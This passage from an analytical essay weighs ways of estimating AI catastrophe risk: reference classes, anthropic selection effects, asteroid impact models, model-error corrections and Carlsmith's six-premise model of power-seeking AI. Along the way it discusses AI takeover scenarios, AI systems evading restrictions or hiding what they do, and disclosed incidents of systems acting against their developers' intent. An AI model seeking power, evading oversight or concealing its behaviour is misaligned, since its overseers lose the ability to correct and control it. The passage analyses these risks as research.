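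Humanity's survival provides a much longer record. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to put an upper bound on the annual risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. If the annual risk were 1 in 87,000, our species would have had about a one in ten chance of lasting this long, and if it were 1 in 14,000, about a one in a million chance. They found these bounds consistent with the fossil record of other mammals and other human species, and with the frequency of large asteroid strikes and mass extinctions.

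The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced, and they warn against dismissing the risks of future technologies, including artificial general intelligence. For scale, an AI risk of 10% per decade would be about 150 times the highest natural risk they consider at all compatible with our survival.

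### Records kept by survivors

A record of survival may also be misleading because nobody would be around to record the alternative. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. A period passes without an eruption 50% of the time and with a survivable one 5% of the time. Survivors will therefore find eruptions in about one in eleven periods, although the true rate is 5.5 times higher. If every eruption killed everyone, survivors would find no eruptions, whatever the true rate was. On this view, a record without catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and for events that nobody could survive it may be no evidence at all.

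*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that this leaves out something else the survivors know, which is that life survived every period. If the true eruption rate were 50%, life would have less than one chance in 100,000 of lasting twenty periods. If it were one in eleven, the chance would be about 18%. Long survival is thus strong evidence of a low rate, and Thomas shows that this cancels out the tendency of survivors to see too few eruptions. He imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety and would have lived to see a fatal eruption. She has the same evidence about the volcano as a person on Earth, so they should reach the same estimate. The argument assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist, which Thomas acknowledges is controversial.

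Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure this bias. They supposed that a species can examine its own past only after a long development, such as the emergence of language or science. In their simplest model, the correction raises the limits by less than a factor of two. It is small because a species under constant threat of extinction could reach science only by developing it unusually fast, and would then have a short past, whereas ours is long. The correction becomes large only if science takes close to 200,000 years to develop and almost never develops early, which they find implausible.

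This dispute makes little difference to estimates of AI risk. A few decades without a catastrophe are consistent with a risk of several percent a year, even without correcting for the selection effect. The effect also applies only to outcomes that leave no observers. People might survive being permanently disempowered by AI, so the fact that this has not happened is ordinary, though weak, evidence about the risk.

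### Classes proposed for AI catastrophe

Since AI's own record is so uninformative, forecasters have turned to other events that resemble an AI catastrophe. The extinction of animal species offers the most data. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite fossil estimates for mammals of up to 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which gives a single species about a 1 in 5,600 chance of dying out in a century. These extinctions match the outcome of the forms of AI catastrophe that end in extinction, but their causes were mostly different. Fossil mammals died out through changes in their environment, competition with other species and the occasional mass extinction, not through technology they had built. Humans are also more numerous and widespread than most mammals and eat a wider range of foods, which should put their natural risk below the average. The mammal rate is a fair guess at the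 risk to a species like ours if no new threat appears, but people who worry about AI think it will be a new threat.

A narrower class keeps only the extinctions that followed the arrival of a more capable species. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked at the share of large animals that died out soon after humans reached them, at projections of how many mammal species human activity will eventually destroy, and at how much of other species' resources a capable newcomer takes. Across a wider set of classes, Freitas Groff put the prior probability that AI will control the resources humans now control at between 5% and 60%. This differs from the probability of catastrophe, because people might still decide what the AI systems did with those resources. Some of the classes are also very loose. One treats governments and companies as "superintelligent" compared with individuals,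 and gives a probability between 4.7% and 50% depending on how one measures their share of society's wealth or spending.

Displacement by a more capable species does include the gap in ability that alarms people about AI, but humans caused nearly all the cases. *A response to the Richards et al.'s The Illusion of AI* quotes the sceptics it answers as being unaware of any nonhuman species that drove a less intelligent one to extinction. A thousand extinctions caused by humans are therefore closer to one observation than to a thousand. The response contends that humans could endanger the rhinoceros only because they are so much more intelligent. If so, the rate depends on the size of the gap, which nobody can measure for an AI that doesn't exist yet. People also design and train AI systems, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans were like. That could make AI much safer than human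 hunters were, but only if the training works, and a large part of the disagreement among forecasters is about whether it will.

The other human species that met *Homo sapiens* may be a closer match, since they competed with it for the same food and territory. A reader suggested this class in a discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, an account of the same work on reference classes, and the author replied that the true base rate was very unclear. *Homo sapiens* is the last surviving human species, which might suggest a rate near 100%, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say only that our lineage probably drove some of the others to extinction.

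Encounters between human societies are much better documented. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses them to argue that the stronger party often dictates the future while the weaker one loses its agency. This pattern fits permanent disempowerment better than extinction, because conquered peoples have usually survived in some numbers. It does not give a rate, which would require a list of all encounters between stronger and weaker societies, including those that ended in trade, tribute or stalemate. The list would have to include Japan, which kept its independence when far stronger powers arrived in the 1850s. Conquerors also usually wanted their subjects' labour and taxes, but an AI that could run factories by itself might need neither.

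Past technological transformations seem more reassuring. The industrial revolution resembles the development of AI in that competing companies spread a technology through the whole economy before governments understood its effects. But steam engines cannot make plans, and people could not lose control to them as they might to AI. No transformation has caused human extinction, so the rule of three applies, and the upper bound depends on what counts as a case. If there have been ten transformations as large as the industrial revolution, the upper bound on the probability that the next one causes extinction is 26%. If a forecaster counts 10,000 inventions, the bound falls to 0.03%, but nobody expected most of those inventions, such as the zip fastener, to be dangerous. Restricting the class to threatening inventions is more sensible, but it leaves few cases, and someone has to judge which inventions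 were threatening.

The remaining candidate for a reference class is events that killed a large share of humanity. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about 2% a year. For events that killed at least 10%, the rate is 0.2% a year, or roughly one event in five centuries. These disasters resemble AI catastrophe in the scale of the harm and the failure of institutions to contain it, but most events of this size are wars, epidemics or famines. Industrial accidents, which are more like a laboratory losing control of its product, have never killed close to 1% of humanity. A forecaster could assume that an event ten times deadlier than the 10% level would be ten times rarer, which gives 0.02% a year for human extinction, but a single case at the 10% level does not support that assumption.

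### Tetlock's defence of reference classes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave rise to the term "superforecasting", thinks that events which look unique usually belong to some usable reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his discussion of whether Greece would leave the eurozone in 2015, which no country had ever done. Tetlock suggested treating an exit as a failed negotiation, or more narrowly as a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or more narrowly still as a forced currency conversion. He makes the same point about the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. On this view, a forecaster can use the rate of similar events even if the event itself has never happened. Even a rough rate gives her a starting point that doesn't depend on how vividly she can imagine the outcome.

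Narayanan and Kapoor answer that extinction by AI is far more unusual than any of Tetlock's examples. They object that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths have no bearing on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that we can learn something qualitative from past breakthroughs and disasters, but say that in practice analysts choose the reference class by intuition.

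People also choose the reference class for car insurance by intuition, so the more important question is how much the choice affects the estimate. It would matter little if Tetlock's three classes gave rates within a factor of two or three of each other, but the classes for AI give rates that differ far more. Over fifty years, the mammal extinction rate gives a risk of about 0.01%, while even the low end of Freitas Groff's range for AI control of resources is 5%. Part of that gap arises because one figure is for extinction and the other is for loss of control, so forecasters disagree about which outcome the past cases should resemble as well as which causes.

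Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no single reference class supports a usable figure for the whole event. Their argument is weaker against a forecaster who uses separate classes for parts of the event. The forecaster could ask how often new technologies arrive by the date experts predicted, and how often companies' AI systems do things their operators tried to prevent. Past cases can help answer both questions, but the forecaster still has to decide how to combine the answers.

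### AI incidents as precursors

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI systems behaved in ways the companies did not intend. These incidents resemble loss of control over AI much more closely than the extinction of the mammoth does. They might serve as precursor data, a record of minor events used to estimate the rate of major ones.

Other fields successfully use near misses to estimate the probability of disasters. Beard and colleagues describe a proposal by the catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo to count near misses as well as disasters. Suppose the probability that an asteroid of a certain size hits the Earth is 0.4% a year. A century of records would contain no hits about two-thirds of the time, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3% a year, more than seven times the true rate. But if we ignore gravity, an asteroid on a random course is 100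 times as likely to pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre as to hit it. Astronomers who had seen 40 such passes in a century could therefore infer the correct rate without having seen a hit. They know from geometry what fraction of near misses would have been hits, but nobody knows what fraction of AI incidents would have been catastrophes with slightly worse luck.

Where researchers have no such fraction, they can assume that event sizes follow a particular mathematical distribution and extrapolate from common small events to rare large ones. Beard and colleagues found studies that assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks and for solar flares, and one that assumed an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza pandemics. Under a power law, frequency falls by the same factor each time the size of an event is multiplied by ten, whereas under an exponential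 distribution it falls by the same factor each time a fixed amount is added to the size, which makes enormous events extremely rare.

Estimates of how often very large incidents will happen depend heavily on the assumed distribution of incident sizes. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI incidents causing more than $1 million of damage happen 100 times a year, and those causing more than $10 million happen 10 times a year. If the sizes follow a power law, an incident causing more than $1 trillion of damage should happen about once in 10,000 years. If they follow an exponential distribution, it will practically never happen. Both curves fit the two data points perfectly. The power-law estimate is also very sensitive to the data. If the larger incidents happened 20 times a year instead of 10, a trillion-dollar incident would happen about once in 160 years.

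More incidents would help decide between the curves, but only for the range of sizes they cover. Beyond that range, the forecaster has to assume that large events arise in the same way as small ones. Beard and colleagues warn that such extrapolations fail when the underlying process changes abruptly, and many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect such a change. In their view, a company can shut down a misbehaving system today, and the catastrophe would begin with one it can't shut down. If they are right, a long list of contained incidents would be consistent with either a high or a low risk of catastrophe. A fall in the number of incidents could even be a bad sign if it happened because systems had become better at hiding what they did.

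The disclosures also lack some of the data an insurer would want. An insurer knows how many drivers it covers as well as how many crashed. To turn incidents into a rate, a forecaster would need the number of tasks the AI systems carried out, a stable definition of an incident, and some assurance that the companies noticed and reported every incident. Otherwise, a rise in reported incidents might mean only that people were using AI more or that companies were watching it more closely. With that information, the forecaster could make a respectable frequency-based estimate of how often AI systems evade a restriction.

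Cosmos Institute compares this situation with the early months of Covid. Researchers then had data on hospital admissions and the severity of cases, and epidemiological models that connected those data to the eventual number of deaths. They could check the models against deaths as they occurred. AI researchers have data on deceptive behaviour and on failures of their training methods, but no model that connects the data to extinction. Beard and colleagues note that Yampolskiy has extrapolated from past AI failures, but without producing a probability. To produce one, he would need an account of how a contained failure grows into one that nobody can contain. Past incidents would then supply the inputs to a model.

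## Physical and causal models

A model can give an event a probability even if nothing like it has happened before, which makes models attractive for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe. An engineer might work out from the shape of a valley and the height of a levee that a town will flood whenever more than 200 mm of rain falls in a day. If that much rain falls in 1% of years, the town has a 1% chance of flooding in any given year, even if it has never flooded.

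### What deduction contributes

The engineer's deduction connects rain to flooding, but the 1% comes from the rainfall records. A probability can't be deduced from premises that don't contain one. Confidence in the premises does, however, limit how unsure someone can be of the conclusion. If two premises together imply a conclusion, someone who is 95% sure of each should be at least 90% sure of the conclusion, because each premise adds at most 5 percentage points of doubt. With 30 premises at 99% each, that minimum falls to 70%.

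Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* retells a Sherlock Holmes story in which a probability enters a deduction almost unnoticed. A suspect is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts, and has smashed four of them when Holmes offers odds of exactly two to one on catching him that night. The first three can't have held the jewel, since he kept searching. If it was in the fourth, he won't strike again. If it is in either of the remaining two, Holmes will catch him. The probability of catching him is two-thirds if the jewel is equally likely to have been in any of these last three busts.

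If Holmes had instead thought the fourth bust twice as likely to hold the jewel as either of the others, the same deduction would have given him a probability of one half. The exact odds therefore come from the equal weights, which need their own justification.

### The asteroid calculation

Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroid impact as an exception among existential risks because we have a usable model of it. They describe the method as extrapolating from small impacts to large ones. Collisions in space keep breaking asteroids into smaller pieces, so small ones far outnumber large ones. Boslough (2024), in *The threat from cosmic flotsam*, describes the resulting size distribution as a power law.

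The extrapolation is easy to try. Observers of fireballs put the interval between impacts by objects more than 10 m across at about ten years. According to Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, the frequency of impacts by objects under 100 m falls with the diameter raised to the power of 2.6, or 3.1 if we allow for asteroids that a planet's gravity tears apart. An asteroid 1 km across is 100 times as wide as a 10 m one, so the interval between impacts of that size would be:

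10 years × 100^2.6 ≈ 1.6 million years

10 years × 100^3.1 ≈ 16 million years

A modest change in the exponent alters the estimated time between impacts tenfold. Both estimates are too long because the curve bends for asteroids wider than about 100 m, which are more common than an extrapolation from smaller ones would predict.

Astronomers now get a better figure by counting the large asteroids themselves. Nesvorný and colleagues started from more than 15,000 near-Earth objects that a telescope survey detected between 2013 and 2022. They worked out how likely the survey was to miss an object on each kind of orbit, and used infrared measurements of 428 objects to convert brightness into size. They concluded that about 830 near-Earth objects are wider than 1 km. Calculations of their orbits give each one slightly less than a 2 in 1,000 chance of hitting the Earth in a million years:

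830 × 0.0019 ≈ 1.6 impacts per million years

That is one impact every 640,000 years or so, or a probability of about 1 in 6,400 per century.

The calculation also needs a threshold for how large an impact must be to cause a catastrophe. In *The Impact Hazard*, Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993) defined a global catastrophe as one that kills more than a quarter of humanity. They set the threshold at an energy of 500,000 megatons of TNT, which a stony asteroid about 1.6 km across would release. Such an impact would throw enough fine dust into the stratosphere to cool the Earth's surface by a few degrees for months. Harvests would fail around the world, and few countries store a year's supply of food. The death toll would depend on how well societies coped, which Morrison and colleagues thought very difficult to estimate, so they allowed for a threshold ten times lower or higher.

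We can estimate the probability of a global catastrophe at each threshold by interpolating between the modern impact rates for different asteroid sizes. The probability per century is roughly 1 in 20,000 for the middle threshold, about 1 in 4,000 for the lowest and about 1 in 130,000 for the highest. Uncertainty about how people would cope changes the estimate by a factor of more than 30, while uncertainty in the count of asteroids changes it by less than a tenth.

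| Step | Basis | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| About 830 near-Earth objects are wider than 1 km | Observation, corrected for objects the survey missed | About 7% either way |
| One of them hits the Earth every 640,000 years | Physical theory, applied to observed orbits | 570,000 to 660,000 years |
| Dust from a large impact cools the Earth | Physical theory, with evidence from volcanoes and nuclear tests | Large, with no recent impact to check it against |
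| An impact above 500,000 megatons kills a quarter of humanity | Assumption about farming and society | A factor of ten either way |
| Impacts happen at random, at a steady average rate | Assumption | Showers of comets could raise the rate for a time |

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the calculation is possible only because an asteroid impact is "a purely physical system". That is true of the impact rate but not of the death toll. Baum (2018) argues that the threshold for global catastrophe is deeply uncertain and may not exist. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute adds in its summary of the paper, *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold*, that if we don't understand asteroid risk well, we don't understand nuclear war or pandemics well either. So the asteroid and AI cases differ only in degree. The asteroid calculation involves society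 only in its last step, whereas a model of AI catastrophe would need assumptions about companies and governments almost from the start.

The threshold also concerns a milder event than extinction. Morrison and colleagues thought an impact just above it would probably destabilize civilization without endangering the species. They put the probability that a large comet causes human extinction at less than 1 in 100 million per year, or 1 in a million per century. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the threshold in terms of the collapse of global agriculture, so the probability based on it is for a catastrophe that people could survive.

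These are all long-run averages, but astronomers have more specific information about the present century. *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues, 2023) reports that surveys have found about 95% of the near-Earth objects wider than 1 km, and that none of these threatens the Earth in the next 100 years. Counting only the undiscovered 5% cuts the 1 in 6,400 to about 8 in a million, excluding comets from the outer solar system. Boslough warns that part of this reduction may be illusory, because newer simulations suggest that smaller asteroids than expected could cause a global catastrophe.

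### When the model may be wrong

A model's output is the probability of an event on the assumption that the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it is not. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument for the estimate is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for safeguards. Suppose a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. Ord and colleagues imagine a reader who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The second half of the formula comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the report's figure were one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

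An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was only 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody then knew that radioactivity was also heating it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left an important lithium reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic, even when lives depend on it. Studies of hospitals suggest that 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

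These error rates partly answer an objection from Narayanan and Kapoor. They point out that forecasters can't use a model to estimate the probability that the model is wrong, and conclude that any forecaster who allows for model error is guessing. But researchers can count how often comparable arguments have failed, which gives P(not A) some frequency-based support, although they still have to decide which arguments are comparable. The objection is much stronger against P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, because no record of errors helps to estimate it. Ord and colleagues accept that we have very little idea what value to give it.

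They applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together near Geneva. Some people feared that a collision could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a reply with several arguments against this danger. Various physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions, would already have left black holes of that kind inside the Earth. If black holes could be both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

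Each argument supports the conclusion even if the one before it fails, so together they make a much stronger case than any one alone. If two independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1 in a million. But arguments about the same black holes are unlikely to be fully independent, because a mistake about gravity could undermine more than one of them.

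Giddings and Mangano didn't publish a probability. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, speaking in Oxford, mentioned probabilities of less than 10^−40. Ord and colleagues thought it generous to grant that the published argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. If we also suppose a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster in that case, we get:

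P(X) ≈ 10^−40 + 0.001 × 0.0001 ≈ 1 in 10 million

The 10^−40 adds a negligible amount to this total. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a probability of 1 in 10 million amounts to 650 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues started instead from an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. Staying under it would require the chance of disaster given a flawed argument to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified so low a figure.

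A physicist could reasonably reply that even if all the arguments failed, we would have no reason to expect a dangerous black hole, and that 1 in 1,000 is far too high. That may well be right, but it is a judgment rather than an output of the model. This is why very low calculated probabilities are fragile. When the calculated probability is much smaller than the chance of a mistake, the overall probability depends almost entirely on how likely the catastrophe would be if there were a mistake.

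Such a mistake was made in the safety case for an earlier collider on Long Island. Physicists had calculated that the chance of it producing a form of matter that could consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the calculation. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, more than a million times the limit the physicists had calculated. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety case had not allowed for a selection effect, since observers can only find records of a past they survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, so fixing the flaw did not reveal a larger risk.

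The correction also lowers very high estimates. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% comes from an argument that AI is uncontrollable, someone who sees a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is, should lower the estimate to about 97.5%. A small chance of error makes little difference to a middling estimate such as 10%, but the chance that a model of AI catastrophe is wrong may be close to one half. At even odds, a modelled 10% becomes 5.5% if a forecaster thinks the risk is 1% when the model is wrong, and 20% if she thinks it is 30%.

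### Three tests of a supporting model

A sceptic therefore needs some reason to think that P(A) is high. We can ask three things of a model before accepting its number:

1. Has its structure been through tests that it could have failed?
2. Are its inputs measurements rather than guesses?
3. Can anyone check its outputs on smaller or more common cases?

The impact rate does well on all three. Astronomers use the same laws of motion to predict where asteroids will be, and they can see when a prediction fails. They count the asteroids and measure their orbits. They can also study smaller impacts from the craters on the Moon. The rate that Nesvorný and colleagues calculated falls roughly between two standard estimates from crater counts.

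The model fits the fireball record less well. It predicts an impact by an object wider than 10 m every 40 years, whereas fireball observations indicate about one every ten years. Nesvorný and colleagues call this a problem and suggest that they may have misjudged how reflective small asteroids are. *NEOMOD 2* (2023), on an earlier version of the model, found that allowing for asteroids that break up near planets raised the rate of small impacts from 0.034 to 0.06 a year, closer to the fireball record. The fourfold discrepancy matters, but it is much smaller than the disagreements about AI, and astronomers could discover it only because small impacts are common enough to count.

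Estimates from different periods also agree fairly well. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) collects estimates of how often objects wider than about 140 m hit the Earth. They range over a factor of 50, but one from 1958 implies an impact roughly every 22,000 years, almost exactly the modern figure. Nugent's team also simulated five million objects over 150 years and found three impacts, which implies about one every 11,000 years for the real population. They took the orbits from the *NEOMOD 2* model, so their result checks other people's calculations more than it checks the model.

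The part of the asteroid model that estimates deaths from impacts does much worse. Nugent and colleagues note that scientists have little data to validate models of global effects. Volcanic eruptions help to test the predictions of cooling, but they can't show whether a quarter of humanity would starve. The influenza model that Beard and colleagues discuss is weak in its inputs. Few people would dispute its structure, but the two teams that used it put in very different numbers.

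### Forecasts from computing power

Narayanan and Kapoor mention one family of AI forecasts that does use a model. To predict how much computing power artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) would need, forecasters assume that it would need roughly as many computations as a human brain, and estimate how many the brain performs. They can then combine this estimate with the trend in computing power to get a date for its arrival.

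If matching the brain takes 1,000 times as much computing power as a company can now afford, and the amount it can afford doubles every year, the company will reach that level in about ten years, since 2^10 is 1,024. If the estimate for the brain is wrong by a factor of 100, the date moves by less than seven years. Rapid growth in computing power therefore makes the forecast surprisingly insensitive to errors in that estimate, as long as the growth continues.

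Some of the inputs, such as the speed and price of computer chips, are measured and well documented, but nobody can directly measure how many computations a brain performs. That estimate depends on how much of what happens inside a neuron matters for thinking, so researchers' estimates could differ by several powers of ten.

The forecast's structure is a bigger problem, because it assumes that a machine with as much computing power as a brain will have comparable abilities. Two programs can use the same amount of computation and differ greatly in what they can do. Better software could bring the date forward by years, and a missing idea could delay it no matter how many chips a company buys. Narayanan and Kapoor call these assumptions "far more tenuous" than the ones in asteroid models. This is fair for the models' estimates of how often asteroids hit, but less obviously fair for their estimates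 of how many people would die.

Forecasters can at least test a model based on computing power by using it to predict when AI will reach a series of narrower abilities, then comparing the predicted dates with what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that forecasting milestones is more achievable than forecasting extinction, and that a good record on milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones. The milestones would have to be well chosen, since Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that exam scores are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. With a good enough record, the model could support a probability for when highly capable AI will arrive.

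A forecast of when such AI will arrive still wouldn't support a probability of catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster has excellent grounds for a 90% chance that it arrives by a certain date, and that the catastrophe can't happen without it. If the chance of losing control once it arrives is 0.1%, the probability of catastrophe through lost control is at most 0.09%. If that chance is 50%, the probability could be as high as 45%. The forecast is no basis for choosing between 0.1% and 50%, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is over the chance of losing control.

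Narayanan and Kapoor examined the reasons participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave for their estimates. They found no quantitative models, especially for the chance that things go badly once powerful AI exists. Some participants imagined an AI that takes over critical systems by persuading the people who run them. Others thought that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Each of these describes how an event might come about, so it could in principle be the start of a model. To get a probability from it, a forecaster has to break it into steps and find a number for each.

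## Decomposed AI risk models: model or judgment?

To build a decomposed model, a forecaster splits a catastrophe into steps, gives each step a probability and combines the results. If the catastrophe requires A, then B, then C, its probability is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The multiplication rule is a theorem, so a sceptic can object to the list of steps or to the numbers, but not to the multiplication. Every number after the first is a conditional probability, so the forecaster has to suppose that all the earlier steps have happened when judging it.

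### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the standard example of a decomposed AI risk model. Carlsmith estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems outside human control will have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. He counts this as an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not people survive. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates later searched two online forums for models of AI catastrophe that put a probability on every step, and found eleven. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten were reviews of it that assigned new probabilities to much the same steps.

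Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the premises above | Running product | Carlsmith's main reasons |
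|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress, which draws on colleagues' research and expert opinion |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many tasks, though collections of specialized systems might do instead |
| APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Developers select systems for their behaviour without directly controlling their objectives, but testing and monitoring might be enough |
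| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Some developers will be careless, though earlier incidents should have put people on their guard |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | Even a trillion dollars of damage is far short of a total loss of control |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | "I haven't thought about this one very much" |

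The fourth premise has the clearest threshold, a trillion dollars. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but a sixteenth of one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States. Phrases such as "strong incentives" and "much harder" are vaguer, so two people who give different probabilities may be interpreting them differently.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Bates could not find an account of which premises had changed. Small changes could have been enough, since six premises at 61% each multiply to about 5%, and six at 68% to about 10%. A reader who considers the first two premises settled, because AI has advanced so far since 2021, and keeps Carlsmith's other four credences gets 9.9%.

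Moving every premise down by ten percentage points, then up by ten with a cap of 99%, shows how sensitive the result is:

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 = 1.6%

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.99 = 12.5%

Thoughtful people could easily put any of these premises ten points higher or lower, and the answer varies nearly eightfold if all of them move in the same direction. The two premises at 40% matter most, because ten points is a quarter of 40% but only about a tenth of 95%. Carlsmith ran a harsher test, with low and high values for each premise, and got results from about 1% to about 40%. He also reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

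Shifting all six premises the same way exaggerates the uncertainty if the errors are unrelated, since some would cancel out. With independent errors of about ten points each, the range would be roughly 3% to 8%. But the errors are probably related. Someone who underestimates how hard it is to align AI will also tend to underestimate how often AI systems in use will seek power. Carlsmith similarly notes that his own simulations, which drew values for the premises at random, gave a narrower range but missed some of the correlations.

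### The effect of adding steps

Carlsmith discusses several ways a long chain can mislead. One is that people are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the total. A forecaster who never goes above 90% can't give a catastrophe more than 35% if she divides it into ten steps, or more than 12% if she divides it into twenty. That limit holds even if each step is almost certain once the earlier ones have happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that AI is likely to kill everyone, calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy".

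People also find it hard to suppose that the earlier steps have happened. For example, AI might be either hard or easy to control, with equal probability, and a catastrophe might take five steps. If control is hard, each step has a 90% chance of happening, independently of the others, and if control is easy, each has a 10% chance. On its own, each step has a probability of 50%, so a forecaster who multiplies the five probabilities gets about 3%. But if the first step happens, that is strong evidence that control is hard. The second step then has a probability of 82%, and each later step has a probability close to 90% if all the steps before it have happened. The correct probability of catastrophe is therefore about 30%, nearly ten times the forecaster's figure.

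A survey by Bates gives a rough test of whether splitting an event into steps lowers estimates in practice. Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each of six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's, and of the whole event. The average answers for the steps multiply to 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. Among the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Bates took this as a sign that people's answers were consistent. But the products are lower than the direct answers, by about a fifth in the full sample and a quarter in the smaller group, which is the direction Yudkowsky's objection implies.

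The survey doesn't show that splitting caused the gap. If people who give high answers for one step also give high answers for the others, multiplying the group's averages understates the average of their individual products. Respondents may also have had other routes to catastrophe in mind when answering the direct question. To isolate the effect of splitting, a researcher would have to assign people at random to one form of the question or the other.

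Carlsmith replies that a short chain has its own bias, because someone who judges the whole event at once, or in two big steps, may overlook how many separate things have to go wrong. Some events do need many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. These are fair replies, but the size of either bias remains unknown.

Carlsmith also restated the argument with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. This is a weak check, because he tried to keep his probabilities consistent and had grown used to thinking in six premises. The shorter version also drops the requirement for strong incentives, so it covers every case in the longer version and some others. It should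 therefore give a slightly higher figure, but its figure is slightly lower. This inconsistency is trivial, but it is a reason not to read much into the gap between the two figures.

The bias can also run the other way if a forecaster breaks survival, rather than catastrophe, into steps. Carlsmith tried a positive wording, in which the premises describe how humanity might be fine, but he subtracted his original probabilities from 100% to get the new ones, so the result had to be the same. A different list of premises could give a different result. Suppose a forecaster thinks that survival requires six things, including that researchers find a reliable way to align AI, that every leading company uses it and that nobody steals an unsafe system. If she gives each an 80% chance, given the ones before it, humanity's chance of survival is 26% and the probability of catastrophe is 74%. Her reluctance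 to go above 80% now raises her estimate of catastrophe.

### Fault trees and other routes to catastrophe

Carlsmith's chain can also mislead because its conclusion might be true even if one of its premises is false. For example, AI systems could disempower people without meeting his definition of an APS system, or developers could build dangerous ones out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He accepts that the product of his probabilities is therefore a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. He would add a percentage point or two for the missing cases, but calls the adjustment "especially unprincipled". He does not count catastrophes in which people misuse AI, or in which misaligned AI does fatal harm without seeking power.

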